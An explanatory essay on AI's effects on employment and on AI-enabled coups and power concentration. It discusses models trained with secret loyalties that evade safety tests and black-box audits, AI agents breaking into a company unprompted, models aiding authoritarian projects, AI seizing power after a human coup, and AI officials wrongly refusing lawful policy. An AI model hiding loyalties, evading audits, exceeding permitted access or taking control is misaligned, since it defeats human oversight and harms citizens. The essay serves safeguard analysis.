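Imas and colleagues think that today's AI is good at many tasks but poor at coordination. If so, their model predicts smaller firms and a different mix of staff, rather than mass unemployment. The studies they cite mostly fit this prediction. Startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups, with smaller proportions of managers and junior staff. In occupations exposed to AI, junior employment has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, mainly because firms hired fewer people, while senior employment has held steady or grown. The largest losses were on freelance websites, where people mostly work alone and coordination matters least.

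Imas and colleagues cite research that found chatbots had almost no effect on total earnings or hours across the whole economy, and a study in which only 3 to 7% of the time saved turned into extra pay. If a chatbot saves an accountant ten hours a month, worth $500, that would raise her monthly pay by $15 to $35. These results date from before firms adopted AI agents, which can take over whole tasks.

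In February 2026, according to AI Frontiers, Jack Dorsey said his company Block would go from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. That fits the prediction of smaller firms, but Block may have had other reasons to shrink, and one company's cuts don't show what is happening to employment as a whole.

It is hard to tell from national statistics how much of any change is due to AI. White-collar employment could fall below its old trend because of AI, but also because of higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic. If AI did the work of millions of people cheaply, output per hour should grow unusually fast, but a smaller effect might not show up in a national average.

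The labour share is no easier to interpret. A fall means that a larger part of income goes to something other than pay, but it doesn't show how much goes to the owners of AI. Higher profits at oil companies or banks would also lower the labour share. Workers can also earn more while the labour share falls. If national income grows by 5% and pay by 4%, a labour share of 50% drops to 49.5%.

National totals also can't show whether firms are replacing staff one at a time or whether AI-based firms are about to undercut their rivals. To find out, Imas and colleagues want researchers to record how much each firm spends on staff and on running AI. They also want tests of how output changes as a firm adds identical copies, each with the same compute, because that would show how close AI is to making giant firms possible.

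## Leaders who no longer need human staff

When an AI copy takes over somebody's job, that person loses both a wage and the chance to refuse an order, resign in protest or tell a journalist what the boss is doing. Rulers and executives have always depended on people who could do these things. In AD 68 the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected the Roman emperor, abandoned Nero for a rival, which ended his reign. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes modern rulers who hope AI will protect them from being abandoned as Nero was.

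Dictators usually prefer loyal mediocrities to talented staff, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to start a coup. AI workers seem to offer talent without that danger. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, a Russian television employee, ran onto a news broadcast with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has since said that some of its presenters don't exist, and that nobody will arrest them or search their homes.

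Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how far a leader could take this. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such AI existed at the time. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company without being told to, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

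More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the rest of the army didn't intervene. Even then, hundreds of soldiers had to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

### Loyal copies, secret loyalties and exclusive access

The first risk factor that Forethought describes is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. Suppose a country has 2 million officials who each work 40 hours a week. AI copies can run all 168 hours of the week, so about 480,000 could cover the same hours. That is less than 2% of the 33 million agents in Epoch AI's lower estimate for the chips shipped through 2027. Most of these jobs, such as issuing permits, need only ordinary competence, so this risk depends more on the number of copies than on exceptional ability.

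This kind of loyalty can develop without anyone planning a coup. An AI company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would slow the work. Those AI engineers might later obey an order to put a secret loyalty into the company's next model, since no law clearly forbids it.

A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for someone else. A chief executive whose staff were all AI copies could have such a model built without any human employee or shareholder finding out. The model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one to control its drones. This would take great skill, because each generation would have to pass safety tests without revealing the loyalty. If it worked, every copy of the model would have the same loyalty, including copies used in offices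 and weapons.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Many employees can now use such models before the public can, but if AI replaces the researchers, only a few executives or officials may have access, and they could conceal how capable the models are. The AI's skill matters most for this risk factor, since a million mediocre hackers may not get into a well-defended military network.

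| Risk factor | What many copies add | What greater skill adds | Does the government or army have to use the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | Enough workers to fill every post | Competence at each job | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | The same hidden aim in every office | The ability to pass tests and shape later models | Yes |
| Exclusive access | Years of planning or research in days | Hacking, weapons or strategy that others can't match | No |

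Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level AI. The higher figure assumes that AI will need no more computation than a human brain does, which is far from certain. But the example of the 2 million officials shows that the first risk could arise with far fewer than a billion copies.

### How a government could replace its officials

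Some governments already want to automate a large part of their work. According to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". Automation on this scale could simply mean that permits are issued faster, and how dangerous it is depends on whose orders the AI copies put first.

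Suppose a popular president in a democracy wants to replace most officials with copies of one model, and asks for a model that puts presidential orders first and checks only briefly whether they are legal. The legislature can still refuse to pay for it, or insist that the copies answer to the law and to the head of each agency. The developer can also refuse to supply it, though a rival may accept the contract.

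Some officials then resign in public and warn journalists about what the president intends, while others are dismissed. Unions can challenge the dismissals in court, but in one of Forethought's scenarios the judges give in to pressure and let the automation go ahead. Few people are then left in the government to refuse an order or leak it.

The copies can then enforce laws that the government never had enough staff to apply. Suppose human tax inspectors could examine only 2,000 of the country's 200,000 firms each year. The copies examine all of them and find mistakes at 40,000. The president has the copies prosecute 300 of these firms, all owned by people who fund the opposition. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limits of this kind still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes them.

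A court that hears these cases one at a time will find that each firm is guilty. It can see the pattern only if it has the records of the other 39,700 firms that made mistakes. An independent auditor with access to the copies' logs could also find the pattern, as could a legislative committee with the power to demand those logs. They would have to act quickly. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved at human speed will automatically work at AI speed.

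In the last stage, the president puts AI copies in charge of the electoral commission, declares an emergency and dissolves the legislature. Judges, regional governments and soldiers could still refuse to cooperate, as long as people do those jobs. A lawsuit like California's against OpenAI would come too late to stop a president who has taken over the courts.

A leader may be able to use AI to control officials without replacing them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, points out that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians can't see everything they do. AI can combine records from separate systems and help a leader find and punish the disloyal. Officials who know that AI monitors every message may also decide not to warn anyone about abuses. Nagawa wants new legal protection for officials' independence.

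But officials sometimes resist for bad reasons. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky reports that local governments began to abandon it in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. A law that protects honest officials from political monitoring would also have to let investigators catch corrupt ones.

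### Training copies to refuse

If copies replace the people who might refuse an unlawful order, developers could train the copies to refuse it, as Forethought recommends. But the law is often unclear in the most important cases. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each tell the copies to ignore the other. If the copies follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writer gains enormous power. If they defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup itself. If they rely on the text alone, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought suggests testing the rules on a huge number of unusual cases, which would catch many of these problems but not all.

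In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested each of five leading models on 138 scenarios to see whether it would help someone gain undue control over other people. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, such as one for a system that would disrupt protests and identify the organisers by their faces. Grok 4 complied with half of the direct requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

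Hall also asked the models to make small changes to programs that were plainly part of an authoritarian project, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall hadn't yet compared their scores with human judgements. Developers have since released stronger models, which may recognise such projects more often.

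The weakness matters for a workforce of copies because a director can divide any project into small jobs. One copy fixes the database, another speeds up the face recognition and a third writes letters to the police. Each job looks harmless on its own. A human programmer might learn the project's purpose from colleagues over lunch, but a copy may see only its own instructions. A safety lead helped teams of agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, and developers could similarly have one copy review the whole project, but only if the director allowed it.

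### Rules, audits and shared access

Published rules of conduct would let voters and opposition parties see whose orders a model puts first, but they help only if somebody can check whether the model follows them. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

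Forethought also recommends writing the rules into contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself, but it can pressure the supplier. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set limits on the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over how the military operates. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot.

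Audits are meant to find secret loyalties in AI models. In a black-box audit, the auditor can question a model but can't look at its weights or training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models in three sizes, the first that researchers built to have secret loyalties. Black-box methods found few of these loyalties, although they did better when auditors knew whom the model served. Checking the training data for planted examples worked reliably.

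A model's loyalty to a leader might appear only in rare situations. For example, the model might give honest advice about everything except investigations of one minister. An auditor who asks 10,000 questions about other subjects would not detect this loyalty, but somebody reading the training data might notice a suspicious group of examples.

Forethought wants auditors to see the weights, the training data, the code and the record of who changed it. A developer could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so others could tell if anyone altered them. Companies may object that giving auditors this access would expose their secrets or slow them down. Auditors may also need AI to search so much material, and the only AI good enough might be the one under suspicion. METR had a similar difficulty when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of a break-in that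 copies of that model had joined.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that more than 60% of US federal employees use AI every day. One of its proposals is a centre, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and security agencies would share information about threats to models. This should help against foreign saboteurs, but less so against a company's own chief executive, who could decide what the company reported.

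Giving several bodies access to the strongest AI would prevent one leader from having it alone. Forethought would make AI's strategic advice available to the public, or at least to all the main parties, but would at first limit its hacking skills to people who protect important systems. Wider access to hacking skills increases the risk of a criminal attack, though it also makes a monopoly less likely. Even fewer people should have access to AI's weapons design skills, with several government bodies watching each other.

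An army can also buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of selling a model with a secret loyalty to the same general, and he needs two of the three models to take over. If these chances are independent, he has about a 0.7% chance of getting enough models, compared with 5% if the army uses one supplier. If all three suppliers used the same AI to write their software, his chance could still be 5%.

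Dividing armed forces is an old way to prevent coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing AI systems in the same way helps only if no single group can block every way of recovering control. For instance, if three suppliers depend on the same data centre, whoever runs it has power over all of them. Forethought also wants to limit how many autonomous weapons one person can command, and to give people a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

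A determined leader could try to cancel all these safeguards, but Forethought still expects them to reduce the risk, because other powerful people would resist some of the cancellations and some leaders would seize power only if it were easy.

### Rivals, soldiers and engineers

A leader with many AI copies would face other people who also have AI. Power is still fairly spread out. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other in AI development. That makes a surprise attack by one company harder. But if AI starts to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could become very large.

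Competition between companies also does little to stop a president who can buy from all of them. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of humanity's future. This assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The number rests on gut estimates, so it deserves little weight, but the reasoning behind it is useful. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting without one account for only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it.

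Physical force is a bigger obstacle for now. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people suggest. He is writing about AI that acts against its owners, however, and a president who already commands an army starts from a much stronger position. Even so, Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance is not the same as enforcement. A camera can recognise a protester, but a police officer still has to make the arrest and may decide not to.

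Better surveillance also produces false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting against its ruler. An AI system that identifies 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If the ruler raises the threshold for flagging someone, the system may flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 700 plotters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers can't escape this trade-off, and that China's government has alternated between tight and loose settings.

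A ruler would also need engineers to run the machines. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians" because they could delay a warning or switch off a camera without the leadership noticing. A ruler can't easily judge or replace them. After many IT specialists left Russia in 2022, the government gave those who stayed tax breaks for their firms, cheaper mortgages and exemption from the military call-up.

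Most autocracies would have to rent the best AI from abroad. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large new data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the US lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler who had replaced all officials with copies of those models would have had no working civil service during the shutdown.

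These objections are strong for a coup that relies on the AI of 2026, but much weaker for one that relies on the AI Forethought has in mind, which could maintain itself and control robot soldiers. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. Leaders' need for soldiers and engineers therefore protects other people only until AI can do that work, which is a reason to put the safeguards in place before then.

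### Whether copies should judge their orders

Training AI to refuse orders also creates a danger. Suppose a newly elected government passes a lawful tax cut, but the AI officials misread the constitution and conclude that the cut is illegal. Some human officials might make the same mistake, but the others would carry on. If all 480,000 copies stop work together, a private developer's error blocks the lawful policy of an elected government.

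Hall describes this side of the argument fairly. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be ordinary administration or censorship, and a model often lacks the information to distinguish them. Elected governments and courts already exist to decide what officials may do, and companies shouldn't take over that role. But an AI with no values of its own becomes a tool for whoever gives the orders. Hall wants models to understand what they are helping to build, and public institutions to decide what the models should do about it.

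Letting AI copies refuse orders is easier to defend if refusing doesn't put them in charge. A copy could stop work on one order and alert a court or legislative committee, leaving the decision to people. Forethought proposes such alerts for when somebody asks for help with a coup. Too many alerts could still paralyse a government, so the court or committee would need enough staff to answer quickly.

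A leader's trust in obedient AI also doesn't make it safe. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the analysis, argues that a human coup would make it very easy for AI with its own aims to seize power. The leader would have handed the army to the AI copies and couldn't use people to control them. Forethought accepts that AI might help someone carry out a coup and later remove that person.

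### Losing influence without a plot

People might lose their influence even if nobody wants to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that small steps in AI development could erode human influence over the main systems of society, such as the economy and the state. Firms and ministries would each replace staff to save money or time, and no AI would have to be hostile. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could still be a permanent catastrophe for humanity.

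Leaders might not notice that they are losing control over policy. A finance minister may choose between three budgets drafted by AI copies, with no staff left who could draft an alternative. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a narrower version of this, in which officials keep the power to sign policies but machine systems determine which policies are possible.

Drago and Laine (2025) focus more on what rulers and companies would want in their essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable to their citizens. In the introduction, Drago and Laine write that if all work were automated, the economy would no longer need ordinary people.

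Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education and later collects $300,000 in tax on her earnings. Even a selfish ruler gains from funding her schooling. If AI does the work she would have done and she pays only $20,000 in tax, the ruler loses $80,000 on each child. As labour's share of income falls, the ruler's revenue depends less on citizens and more on whoever owns the data centres, and he would no longer have to fear strikes.

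Oil income doesn't necessarily make a country undemocratic, as Norway shows, and voters could demand a share of AI's profits while their votes still count. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work. A country where almost nobody's work is needed would be a new test of whether elections alone can protect people. Forethought lists this loss of accountability among the factors that could make a coup easier, so the slow process and the sudden one may occur together.

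*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will improve without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because millions of people who have lost their jobs might elect a government that restricts AI, although a government that feared falling behind a rival country might continue developing it.

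People can also use AI to defend themselves. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein argues that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but also helps citizens organise and makes corruption harder to hide. These uses help most where a government still has to care what citizens think.

Audits for secret loyalties wouldn't help against gradual disempowerment, because nothing about it is secret. Kulveit and colleagues call for better data on human influence, regulation and cooperation between countries. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes more specific limits on governments: AI systems introduced in an emergency would end automatically on a fixed date, independent boards could withdraw permission for others, and the state would have to report publicly on its use of AI. An automatic end date is useful only if the government can manage without the system. It would therefore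 have to keep paying enough trained officials to take the work back, even in years when the copies do it more cheaply.
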